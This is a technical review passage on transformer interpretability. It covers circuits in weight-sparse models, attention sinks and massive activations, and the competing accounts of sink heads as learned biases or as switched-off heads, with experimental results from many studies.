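A write direction in GPT-2 small normally has 768 non-zero entries, and it is hard to tell which matter. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models that avoid this problem by having very few non-zero weights. The models resemble GPT-2 but are trained on Python code. After every training step, the researchers keep the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. The proportion they keep starts at 100% and shrinks during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. At that sparsity, if the residual stream has 2,000 coordinates, which they call channels, a column of W_O would have two non-zero entries on average.

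Sparse training gives the residual stream's raw coordinates a special status that they lack in the ordinary architecture, because rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero and break the sparsity constraint. Each value channel of a head (an entry of its value vector) can write to only a few residual channels, which can be identified from the nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues find the parts of a model that matter for a task by learning an on-off mask for each neuron, each attention channel, and each read from or write to a residual channel. The mask freezes every part it switches off at that part's average value over the training data. They then look for the smallest set of parts that still does the task well. They used 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. On average, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from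 ordinary models with a similar loss on the training data.

One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. The first MLP layer reads the opening token and produces two signals. The signal on channel 985 is positive for both single and double quotes, so it detects that there is a quote. The signal on channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
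2. Head 82 in layer 10 uses the first signal as a key, through its channel 1. The last token in the string has a constant positive query, so the head attends to the opening quote.
3. The head's value channel 0 reads the second signal, which gives a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single one.
4. One column of W_O turns this value into an output, which makes the matching closing quote more likely.

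If a is the attention to the opening quote, v the value on channel 0, and w the corresponding column of W_O, the circuit's part of the head writes

output = a v w

The vector w is the same for every string, so this part of the output always lies on one line. The type of quotation mark determines the sign of v. Suppose v is 1 for double quotes and −1 for single quotes, both are equally common, and a is always 1. The direction share is then 1, but the mean output is zero. The output is therefore very unlike a bias, even though it lies along a fixed direction, and replacing it with its average would remove the information the task needs.

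The description applies to the part of the head that the task uses. The two MLP neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues also checked what these parts do across all the training data, and found that only some keep the same meaning.

Another circuit, which determines whether the model closes a flat list or a nested one, includes a head with an even simpler write. In layer 2, value channel 12 of head 125 detects opening brackets. The head's queries are nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it attends almost equally to all the tokens so far. It averages the bracket signal over these tokens and writes the average to a single residual channel, 1249. A head in layer 4 reads this channel through its query and writes a "nested list" signal only if the average is high enough.

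Gao and colleagues predicted from the weights that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly. The first head takes an average, so extra tokens dilute the bracket signal. If each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0, two brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The model did make this mistake, even without any pruning, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

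A correct prediction on new inputs supports reading weights better than a plausible list of tokens does. But the researchers still needed tasks and data to find the relevant parts, spent about a day on each circuit, and removed some redundant parts by hand in the list example. It is also disputed whether pruned circuits of this kind are faithful to the full model.

Gao and colleagues expect weight-sparse models to remain far too inefficient to match the most capable models. To study an existing model, they train a sparse one alongside it, with maps called bridges that convert activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. The results so far are preliminary. The bridges match the two models' residual streams but not their heads, so a head that writes one direction in the sparse model may have no counterpart in the original.

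## The view that these heads supply a learned bias

A head can write the same vector at every position without an unusual OV matrix if it always attends to a token whose own vector never changes. On this view, many heads in trained language models attend to such a token, usually the first in the text, and each adds its own version of that token's constant vector to the residual stream. The constants they add are useful to the model. Sun and colleagues made the main case for this view in 2024, and later work has confirmed only some of their results.

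*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, calls this explanation "implicit attention bias" and lists it alongside the theory that the heads are switched off. Under both explanations, the heads attend to a fixed token. The explanations differ on whether the vector the heads write as a result does anything useful.

### How one token comes to hold a constant

Attention sinks can receive more attention than all the other tokens together. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 texts, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average, compared with about 3% if attention were split evenly.

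Sun and colleagues connected these sinks to massive activations, which they define as values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards most of the attention goes to the tokens that have them. Only the first token has them in GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, but in Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B they also appear on delimiters and words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". Massive activations occur at the same coordinates in every text (1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B).

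They suggest that these tokens are convenient places to store a constant. Every text has a first token, and overwriting a full stop loses little information. The delay until layer 2 or later may let the model copy a token's meaning elsewhere before the constant swamps it.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, a paper from a different group, explain why the stored vector hardly depends on the word. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP produces the massive activations. For a token that triggers them, the MLP's output in a massive coordinate c is approximately

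output_c = λ_c (s · x)²

where x is the token's normalised vector, s is a fixed unit vector and λ_c is a fixed number. The massive coordinates all have nearly the same s, so the ratio between any two of them is the ratio of their λ values, whatever the token. A different first word can therefore only scale them all together, and normalisation removes that change. The layers in between usually add 100 to 1,000 times less to these coordinates, until a late MLP writes similar values with the opposite sign and removes them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that the vector keeps a stable direction once the massive activations have appeared.

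The figures in Sun and colleagues fit this account. Across 100 texts, the two massive activations in Llama 2 7B have the same standard deviation relative to their averages, 5.5%, as we would expect if they rose and fell together.

### Testing the constant in Llama 2

Sun and colleagues then used their split of the attention output to compare the contribution of tokens with massive activations across positions. For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", these tokens are "Summer" and the first full stop. In Llama 2 7B, their contribution is nearly identical at every position in the plot. In each of layers 3, 15 and 30, four other short prompts gave results very similar to one another. The contribution of the other tokens varies, so only part of the attention output is nearly constant.

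This is the most direct evidence that attention to sinks writes a constant, but the comparison is visual and covers only very short texts in one model. In a longer text, a head divides its attention among more tokens, so the share that goes to the sinks could vary more.

Their intervention tests cover far more text. They changed only the massive activations, once, in the layer where these first appear, which in Llama 2 7B means at most four numbers per text. They then recorded perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), and accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

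| Model and change | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their averages | 4.88 | 71.92% |

An accuracy of 37% is no better than guessing on these tests. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. The model therefore depends on the massive activations but not on how they vary from text to text, so they act like a bias.

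The test fixes what the sink tokens contain, but how much each head attends to them can still vary. It is therefore good evidence that the source is constant, but weaker evidence that a head's output is. Setting the massive activations to zero changes the sink tokens' keys as well as their values, so the collapse may occur because the heads lose a constant or because their attention moves to other tokens.

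Image models gave similar results. Some have registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Sun and colleagues replaced every register vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, stayed at 87.0% in the largest model and fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the smallest. This test is stricter than fixing a few coordinates once, because it holds the whole source vector constant in every layer. However, the heads can still vary how much they attend to that vector.

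### Training with an explicit bias

If models develop massive activations because they need a bias in attention, then providing one should make the massive activations unnecessary. Sun and colleagues tested this with the learned key k′ and value v′ in their small GPT-2 models. Let p_i be the attention that position i gives to the extra key, and r_i the average of the value vectors that the head would have computed without it. The new average is

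(1 − p_i) r_i + p_i v′

The extra key and value therefore shrink the ordinary output and add a fixed vector whose size depends on the query. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes the same two effects for prefix-tuning, which adapts a model by adding learned keys and values in front of the text.

They trained three models for 50,000 steps on about 2 billion tokens: a standard GPT-2, one with a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one with the extra keys and values. All three predicted held-out text equally well. Only the third had no massive activations, and most of its attention went to the extra keys, even in the first layer. The attention sink seems to have moved from a real token to the extra keys, although *Attention Sink in Transformers* treats it as removed.

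A plain added vector did not work, as already noted, and neither did a key and value fixed at zero:

| Addition to each head | Ordinary output | Added vector | Massive activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned key and value | Shrinks to (1 − p_i) r_i | p_i v′ | Disappear |
| Key and value fixed at zero | Shrinks to (1 − p_i) r_i | None | Remain |
| Plain learned vector | Stays at r_i | v′ | Remain |

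A key fixed at zero always gets a score of zero, so a head can adjust how much it shrinks its output only by changing all its other scores. The version with this key may have failed because of that rigidity rather than because it lacked a constant vector, so its failure doesn't show that a model needs both effects.

An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, tested a more flexible version. They multiplied each attention output by a learned factor that depends on the input, and added no vector. Another design added p_i v′ but left the ordinary output at full size. The massive activations disappeared with the learned factor, as they did with the learned key and value, but remained with both forms of added bias. The researchers conclude that massive activations serve to scale the attention output rather than to supply a constant.

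This is a serious problem for the bias view, because it suggests that the sink is useful for letting the heads write less of everything else. It does not show that the constant vector is useless in models that already have one, because a model could come to rely on a vector that first appeared as a by-product of scaling.

An and colleagues also report that attention to the outlier tokens ranges from 20% to 95% across heads and tokens. If a single head covered that whole range, the vector it writes would be almost five times as large at some positions as at others, so it would be a fixed-direction head but not a learned bias. Some of the range comes from differences between heads, so an individual head may vary less.

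### What held up in other models

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the intervention tests on a wide range of models. These are some of their results on WikiText, with a BOS token at the start of each text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
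| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The result for averages held in almost every case. The clearest exceptions are two Gemma 3 models without a BOS token, whose perplexity rose by up to about 7%. The claim that models depend on their massive activations held for Llama, Mistral and one OLMo model, but not for GPT-2, Phi-2 or OPT. OLMo 2 7B has no massive activations, so a capable model can do without them.

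In GPT-2, setting the massive activations to their average does no harm, but neither does setting them to zero. The model seems to tolerate very different values, so the first result is little evidence on whether the activations act as a bias there. Later layers may rebuild what the test removes, because the test changes the activations only once. Owen and colleagues did find the worst damage mostly in models where the massive activations rise quickly and then stay level, but they call this pattern weak, and it has exceptions.

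They also retrained two models with the extra keys and values. In a GPT-2 trained on 50 billion tokens, the massive activations shrank as before, but the model scored consistently lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the method did not shrink the massive activations. The largest was 1,416 without the extra keys and values and 1,512 with them. From layer 3 to layer 6, attention went mainly to the extra key, and then it returned to the BOS token.

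This weakens the original argument because neither architecture supports both of the results it combined. Sun and colleagues showed that Llama 2 depends on its massive activations and that an explicit bias makes them unnecessary in GPT-2. Owen and colleagues found no such dependence in GPT-2 and no such effect of the bias in their Llama model.

The results for Gemma fit better with the idea that models rely on a fixed token. Without a BOS token, Gemma 7B has no massive activations, and its perplexity on WikiText rises from 6.40 to about 311 million. Gemma may fail on any text that starts in an unfamiliar way, but an ordinary first word doesn't replace the BOS token.

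Later experiments also separated sinks from massive activations. When Owen and colleagues replaced the normalisation layers of their Llama model with a simpler function, the largest activation fell to 47, but attention still concentrated on a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalisation in a way that removed massive activations but kept the sinks, and found that a model can lose either one and still predict text equally well. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that weakening the training signal through the value vectors suppressed massive activations but not sinks. A head can therefore attend to a fixed token that has no massive activations, but something else must then keep that token's vector constant.

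### How GPT-2 comes to attend to the first position

GPT-2 adds a learned vector p_j for each position j to the token's embedding at the start. It also has biases on its queries and keys. Before division by the square root of the head's dimension, the score that position i gives to position j is

(W_Q x_i + b_Q) · (W_K x_j + b_K)

The two terms with b_K are the same for every j, so the softmax cancels them. This leaves

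(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) + b_Q · (W_K x_j)

The second term doesn't depend on the token that is attending. If it is large for one position, every later token attends more to that position. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that, in most heads in layers 4 to 11, this term is much larger for the first position than for any other.

The cause is in the first layer. Its MLP turns p_1 into a vector with three very large coordinates, 138, 378 and 447, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. The second term can also be written as a sum over coordinates c of the residual stream:

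b_Q · (W_K x_j) = Σ_c g_c x_jc, where g = W_Kᵀ b_Q

In almost every layer, g is also especially large at those three coordinates. At the first position, the large values are multiplied by large weights, which produces a high score. Other positions lack the large values, and their positional vectors point away from the query bias.

Tokens in the second half of a 40-token text can attend to about 30 positions on average. If the other 29 all have the same score, then for the first position to get 56% of the attention, its score must be about 3.6 higher than theirs after the division.

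Ran-Milo and colleagues checked the mechanism by changing one part of the model at a time:

| Change | Average attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 25.1% |
| Give the first position the second position's vector p_2 | 1.7% |
| Swap the processed positional signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% |
| Make the same swap with the raw positional vectors | 55.7% |
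| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 56.1% |
| Skip all MLPs | 28.3% |
| Remove all positional vectors | 9.9% |
| Remove the three large coordinates from the key weights | 36.7% |
| Remove three random coordinates from the key weights | 56.3% |

Deleting the first token's embedding makes almost no difference, so the sink depends on position rather than the word. This supports the bias view, which requires a source that stays the same across texts. Some attention to the first token remains after most of the changes, so other parts of the model also contribute. Ran-Milo and colleagues don't claim to know what the sink is for. Their tests measure where the heads attend, but not whether the model uses what the heads write.

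Coordinate 447 shows how a massive activation reaches a head's keys:

1. Early MLPs raise it to about 3,000 at the first position, and layer normalisation then divides it by roughly 100.
2. The head multiplies the result by column 447 of W_K, a fixed vector of 64 numbers. This spreads the single large coordinate over all 64 entries of the key, so it no longer stands out.
3. Rotating the space of queries and keys so that this column lies along one axis makes the pattern visible again. From about layer 4 onwards, nearly all queries have a positive component along that axis, so a larger value at coordinate 447 raises the first token's score.

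For one short prompt, adding 0.1 to the normalised coordinate increased attention to the first token in 99.9% of head-position pairs in layers 4 to 11. Subtracting 0.1 had the opposite effect.

Head 0 in layer 7 also gives the first token most of its attention, although most of its queries have a negative dot product with that token's complete key. The negative sign comes from the key bias, which has no effect on attention, and the dot products with the other keys are even lower.

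The massive value seems optional in GPT-2 too. One modified version replaces the first token's residual stream with a separate learned vector at each layer, so the source is the same for every input. The entries of that stream stay between −3 and 3 during training, but later tokens still attend heavily to the first position.

Llama has no query biases, so it must produce its sinks in another way. An and colleagues found that, in layer 3 of Llama 2 7B, tokens with massive activations line up with the queries in coordinates 58 and 122 of the head's internal space. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also occur in transformers without MLPs and in transformers without positional vectors. Different models seem to produce the same attention pattern in different ways, so a model without the GPT-2 mechanism may still have heads with a fixed source.

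### What the view requires

None of this requires a low-rank OV matrix, because a head that always reads the same vector x_1 writes a multiple of M x_1 whatever the rank of M. In Llama 2 7B, with m_a and m_b for the columns of M that match the two massive coordinates left after normalisation, the vector that the head writes at full attention is approximately

M x_1 ≈ 55 m_a − 32 m_b

A search for uneven singular values could miss such a head. One can still calculate the head's constant from the weights, but only after running the model to find out what the sink token contains.

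Each head has its own M, so one stored vector can produce a different constant in every head. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations last from layer 2 to layer 30, and each layer has 32 heads, so the same token could supply around 900 different constants. GPT-2 small has an ordinary bias in every layer and still puts more than half of its attention on the first position, presumably because attention can also vary how much of the constant is added. The more a head varies this amount, the less its output resembles a bias.

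A head can act as a learned bias only if its attention to the sink is steady. Suppose one head's attention to the sink averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and another's averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.25. What each head writes from the sink always lies along one direction, but the standard deviation of its length is about 6% of the mean for the first head and 50% for the second. Only the first could act as a learned bias, and only if M x_1 is long compared with what the head writes from other tokens. That condition is often in doubt because sink tokens tend to have short value vectors.

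## The view that these heads are switched off

If the sink token's value vector is close to zero, a head can give that token nearly all of its attention and still add almost nothing to the residual stream. On this view, that is why heads attend to it. A head that is useful only on certain texts attends to the first token the rest of the time, which researchers call a no-op. Its attention pattern looks the same as that of a head that supplies a learned bias, but the constant it writes is too small to matter.

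### The argument from softmax

The simplest way for a head to switch off only when its output isn't useful is to give a high attention score to a token whose value vector is near zero. The head can't give every token a weight of zero, because softmax weights are positive and sum to 1. Spreading the attention evenly doesn't reliably work, because an average of many value vectors keeps whatever they have in common. Setting W_O to zero would remove the head's output on every text, including those where it is useful.

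*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) states part of this as a lemma. If all the attention goes to the sink, the head's output is the sink's value vector multiplied by W_O. The output is then near zero only if that product is near zero, and exactly zero only if the product is exactly zero. The paper also describes an experiment in which a single attention head, given random token vectors, had to suppress its output for some queries but not for others, so a head that was always off could not solve the task. Training produced a token with a value vector close to zero, and the queries that called for no output attended to it.

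Real heads always give some attention to other tokens. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and 99 of them have equal scores. The remaining token must score 7.5 higher than the others to get 95% of the attention, 9.2 higher to get 99%, and 11.5 higher to get 99.9%. No finite lead gives it 100%.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* traces this argument to the 2023 paper *Quantizable Transformers* and uses it to explain massive activations. Because the leak never reaches zero, training keeps pushing the scores further apart. Layer normalisation compresses large activations before they reach the head, so the earlier MLPs have to produce even larger ones. The survey also describes a feedback loop in which attention to a token tends to make its value vector shrink during training, and the shorter vector makes the token a better place for unused attention. It lists the details of this process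 among the theory's open problems.

### What happens without the sink's value

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) compares the first token in Llama 3 8B with the other tokens. The first token has massive activations, but its keys and values are much shorter than those of the other tokens. It still attracts attention because its keys point in nearly the same direction as most queries, which more than makes up for their short length.

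A short value vector could still matter, so removing it is a more direct test. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports that setting the first token's value to zero causes negligible performance loss. This leaves the attention pattern in place, so the collapse of Llama 2 without its massive activations probably came from attention moving to other tokens rather than from the loss of a constant vector.

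*Contribution Weights* (2026) offers some evidence that the sink's value has a use. It hypothesizes that this vector points partly against the average value vector of the other tokens and so cancels some of what they add. Heads with short outputs normally write at right angles to that average or slightly against it, but when the sink's value is set to zero, the short outputs all move towards the average direction.

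A very short vector is enough to cancel most of the other tokens' contribution. In the earlier example of a head with 90% of its attention on the sink, the sink contributed 0.09 and the other tokens up to 0.10. If the other tokens contribute the full 0.10 in the opposite direction, only 0.01 is left. The sink then writes a nearly constant vector, but that vector brings the head's output closer to zero. Both papers could be right if the small output that appears when the cancellation stops does little harm in most models.

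### Training with a key that has no value

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, 77% of the heads in GPT-2 XL have one, and 99% of those in Llama 3 8B. The researchers then trained a series of small models with the Llama design, each with about 60 million parameters apart from the embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. Some of the models had an extra key that every position could attend to:

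| Addition to each head | Heads with a sink on the extra key | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0% | 3.72 |
| Learned vector added to the output | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

The second and third rows matter most because they show that a key with a value of zero replaces the first-token sink as completely as one with a learned value, with the same loss to two decimal places. In these models, the ability to add a constant vector along with the sink brought no measurable benefit. Gu and colleagues conclude that the sink works like a key bias that stores unneeded attention without having to contribute to the output. An ordinary key bias, by contrast, has no effect on attention.

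Massive activations disappeared in both models that had an extra key. One of these models had a value fixed at zero, so Sun and colleagues' zero key and value probably failed because the key was fixed.

They also fixed the extra value at vectors of different lengths. With a vector of length 1 along a single coordinate, 70% of heads still had a sink on the extra key. That share fell to 44% at length 5 and 1.5% at length 20, where 26% of heads had a sink on the first token instead. The loss hardly changed. Heads apparently avoid a sink that would make them write a large vector. But this is weaker evidence against a learned constant, because the researchers chose these vectors by hand and training could not adjust them.

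If the sum-to-1 rule causes sinks, removing the rule should remove them. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token its own weight between 0 and 1, so all the weights can be small at once. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, and the loss fell slightly, to 3.70. When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so they again added up to 1, the share rose to 30.2%, so the sigmoid itself is unlikely to explain the drop. In models with 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid without division reduced the share from 45% to 2.5%, but the loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 instead of 3.07.

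The sigmoid result shows why sinks form, but a model could still come to rely on what they write.

### "Bias vectors" in the sink token

*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) does not support the bias view, despite its title. The paper uses "bias vector" for the sink token's own state after normalisation and before the learned scale, which it labels b. This vector is a fixed input to the head, not a fixed output like a learned bias. Chen and colleagues argue that the head turns this input into almost no output.

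They first show that b is fixed. In Llama 2 7B, its coordinates vary across texts with a variance of about 0.0001, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. A model can have several such vectors for different kinds of sink token. They then describe three stages:

1. The query and key matrices create the attention sink. Before the key matrix acts, the sink token's vector is roughly at right angles to an ordinary token's. Afterwards, the cosine between their keys is about −0.55. The query matrix turns the queries of ordinary tokens towards the sink's key, with a cosine of about 0.50, while their cosine with ordinary keys is about −0.20.
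2. The match survives changes in position. Llama uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. Two coordinates supply about 75% of the positive part of the sink's score, and they tend to belong to slowly rotating pairs. In about 80% of cases, the two form a single pair, so when rotation moves some of the signal out of one coordinate, the other picks it up.
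3. The value matrix W_V maps b to nearly zero. The vector b lies almost entirely along read directions of W_V whose singular values are close to zero. Chen and colleagues call this a value-state drain.

The second stage explains how a head can attend to the first token from far away. The slow pairs have an index of around 55 out of 64. With the usual base of 10,000, they turn by about 0.00037 radians per token, or 21 degrees over 1,000 tokens, which leaves 93% of the original match. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token.

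The third stage affects what the head writes. If W_V maps the sink's state to nearly zero, then in the earlier formula for Llama 2 7B, 55 m_a − 32 m_b, either the OV columns m_a and m_b are both very short or the two terms nearly cancel.

Chen and colleagues also removed the sink tokens' activations and inserted precomputed average keys and values in later layers. In Llama 2 7B, perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.47 to 5.48, and average accuracy on eight reasoning tests stayed at 62.44%. In Mistral 7B, average accuracy fell from 66.89% to 65.84%. This is a stricter test than fixing a few massive activations once, and it confirms that the sink's contents hardly depend on the text. But the result would be the same whether the inserted values were large or close to zero, so it doesn't distinguish a bias from a no-op. The case for a no-op depends on the analysis of W_V.

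### Attention to the sink as a gate

If the sink contributes nothing, the rest of the head's output has a simple form. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* rewrites it as

output_i = g_i Σ_{j≠s} ã_ij M x_j, where g_i = 1 − a_is

Here s is the sink, a_is is the attention it receives, and ã_ij is the attention to token j divided by g_i, so that the weights on the other tokens again sum to 1. The factor g_i, which corresponds to 1 − p_i for Sun and colleagues' extra key, works as a gate. It equals

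g_i = σ(L_i − score of the sink), where L_i = ln Σ_{j≠s} exp(score_ij)

and σ is the sigmoid function. For example, if L_i is 2 and the sink's score is 5, the gate is 0.05 and the head is nearly off. If a relevant token with a score of 7 then appears in the text, L_i rises to about 7 and the gate opens to 0.88. The same head can therefore be off at one position and on at the next, with no change in the sink.

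An and colleagues' learned scaling factor, which removed massive activations, does the same job explicitly.

The researchers estimated how active each head is by averaging its gate over many tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads have high averages, but many are close to zero. This estimate is based on the sink's value being zero, so a head that wrote a large constant from the sink would wrongly count as inactive. The researchers also cite earlier work in which setting the outputs of more than 25% of heads to zero left accuracy intact. That result is harder to explain if those heads supplied important constants, because zeroing a head's output also removes its constant.

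Inactive heads may waste capacity. The imbalance between heads grows early in training and then levels off. Adding a term to the training loss that encourages more even use of the heads improved models with 0.6 to 2 billion parameters.

### Retraining heads that attend to the first token

Two experiments changed existing models so that their heads attended less to the first token. In *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, Schallon (2026) studied BLOOM, a family of language models from 2022. In four sizes of BLOOM, 31% to 44% of heads attend mostly to the first token. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version, 242 of the 384 heads count as healthy, meaning they give the first token at most half of their attention and don't have an unusually narrow attention pattern.

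BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers each attention score by a penalty proportional to distance. The problem is concentrated in the higher-numbered heads, which have the mildest penalties under the paper's own formula, although Schallon blames steep penalties there. With 16 heads numbered from 0, the slope is 0.71 for head 0 and 0.0039 for head 15, so a token 500 positions back loses about 354 from its score in head 0 but only 2 in head 15. More likely, only the higher-numbered heads can attend to the first token from far away and so use it as a sink.

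Schallon gave the affected heads random query, key and value weights and set their output weights to zero, then trained only those heads. After two rounds, 379 of the 384 heads were healthy. Training the affected heads without the random restart revived none of them, even after 15 passes through the training text.

Training lowered the model's perplexity from 16.99 to 15.10 on the training text but raised it from 21.45 to 28.76 on 12 other prompts. A version trained on web text improved from 32.42 to 29.30 on new web text but also did worse on the 12 prompts.

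Schallon argues that the affected heads were not redundant, but the results show only that the heads could learn to attend elsewhere, which is a weaker claim. Some of the improvement may come from extra training on similar text. When Schallon also restarted 18 heads in another group, 14 of which were already healthy, perplexity on the training text fell further, to a low of 12.70. Because "healthy" refers only to attention, the count of healthy heads doesn't show whether the heads previously wrote a useful constant or nothing.

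Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained whole models. Their method gives every pair of tokens a gate that multiplies the pair's softmax weight by 0 or 1. The chance that a gate is open is the sigmoid of the pair's query-key product. The method does not rescale the weights afterwards, so if all the gates close, the head's sum over tokens is exactly zero. Training reduces the expected number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss near a target.

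In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the gates stayed open, and the loss stayed within 0.01 of its target of 3.50. The original model's loss was 3.48. In the original model, attention to the first token rises after the early layers and stays high. In the retrained model, it occurs mainly in the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 (counting from 0) on.

The no-op view predicts this result, because a head that can write nothing directly no longer needs the sink. The result also shows that, in most layers, GPT-2 can do without constants that depend on attention to the first token. It doesn't show that the original heads wrote nothing, because the model had 1.2 million training steps in which to move any useful constants into its ordinary biases. Draye and colleagues found that the most important heads in the two models overlapped by only about 40% to 50% on two tasks.

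### Recent models with built-in sinks or gates

Some newer models give heads an explicit way to write nothing. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned number to each head's softmax denominator, which has the same effect as a sink token whose value vector is zero. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 multiply each head's attention output by a sigmoid gate that depends on the input. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* finds no first-token sink in GPT-OSS or Qwen3-Next. The survey reports that this kind of gate reduced average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and from 83% to 4% in one layer.

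Many heads in GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-Next are still barely active by the gate measure, much as in Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that heads often need to be off. The low activity can't be a side effect of using an ordinary token as a source of constants, because GPT-OSS-20B's built-in sink has no value vector and Qwen3-Next's gate scales down whatever the head writes.

Built-in sinks don't always replace the first token as the main sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of the GPT-OSS design. The learned sink took most of the unneeded attention in some heads, but in others it received little and the first token remained the main sink. The developers left the learned sink out of their final model, partly for this reason and partly because it added parameters and complexity. The first token may have remained the main sink because some heads use its value, but the attention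 patterns alone can't confirm this.

A simpler change, which the survey calls Softmax-1, adds 1 to the softmax denominator. Since exp(0) = 1, this is the same as adding a key whose score and value are both zero. The survey reports that Softmax-1 cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3% and greatly reduced activation outliers. But Sun and colleagues found that massive activations remained with the equivalent design, so the evidence on Softmax-1 conflicts.

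Gates can also fail to remove sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that in small models, the gate halved the massive activations but did not reduce attention to the first token. The gate's average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the published design, so it rarely came close to shutting a head off. The paper limits this conclusion to the small models it tested.

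The training task made a much larger difference. Models trained to predict every token gave the first token 31.6% of their attention, while models trained only to answer a final question gave it 4.9%, with no loss of recall. Perhaps having to make a useful prediction at every position creates more cases where a particular head should contribute little, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

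### How the no-op and bias accounts differ

*Attention Sink in Transformers* treats the no-op theory as an explanation of why sinks arise, and the implicit bias as a description of what they do once they exist. On this reading, the two accounts are compatible, because softmax forces the model to create a sink, which then adds a constant to the attention output.

The classification obscures a disagreement about the size of the sink's contribution. The no-op account requires it to be negligible, while the bias account requires it to be large enough for later layers to use. The survey bases its case for a bias partly on measurements in Llama 2 7B, where the vector that each head writes from its sinks has a cosine similarity close to 1 across positions. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a vector too short to matter would give the same result. The survey also counts Gu and colleagues' learned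 key as evidence for an implicit bias, even though the version with a value of zero adds no vector.

The survey doesn't sort individual heads into the two groups, but the algebra allows both accounts to hold for different heads in one model. Each head has its own OV matrix, so one may map the sink's state to nearly zero while another maps it to a long vector. Deciding which case applies to a particular head requires measuring its output and testing whether the model uses it.

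Heads that each look switched off could also supply a bias together, because the layer adds up their outputs. Suppose each of 32 heads writes a constant vector of length 0.09 from the sink, as in the example above. The sum has a length of about 0.5 if the vectors point in unrelated directions, and 2.9 if they all point the same way.

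## The view that a head is the wrong unit

Some interpretability researchers expect that several heads routinely perform one function together. For example, 32 heads could jointly supply a constant that none of them supplies alone. On their view, language models contain parts that write along one fixed direction, but such a part is usually a fraction of a head, or a combination of fractions from different heads. A search that measures heads one at a time would then find few fixed-direction heads, even in a layer with many such parts.

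### Attention superposition

This view rests on the hypothesis of attention superposition, in which a layer does more separate jobs than it has heads, so each head carries parts of several jobs and each job is spread over several heads. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2024, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly described a toy model whose geometry strongly resembled superposition among neurons. According to a summary by He and colleagues, the model fitted five known jobs into two heads.

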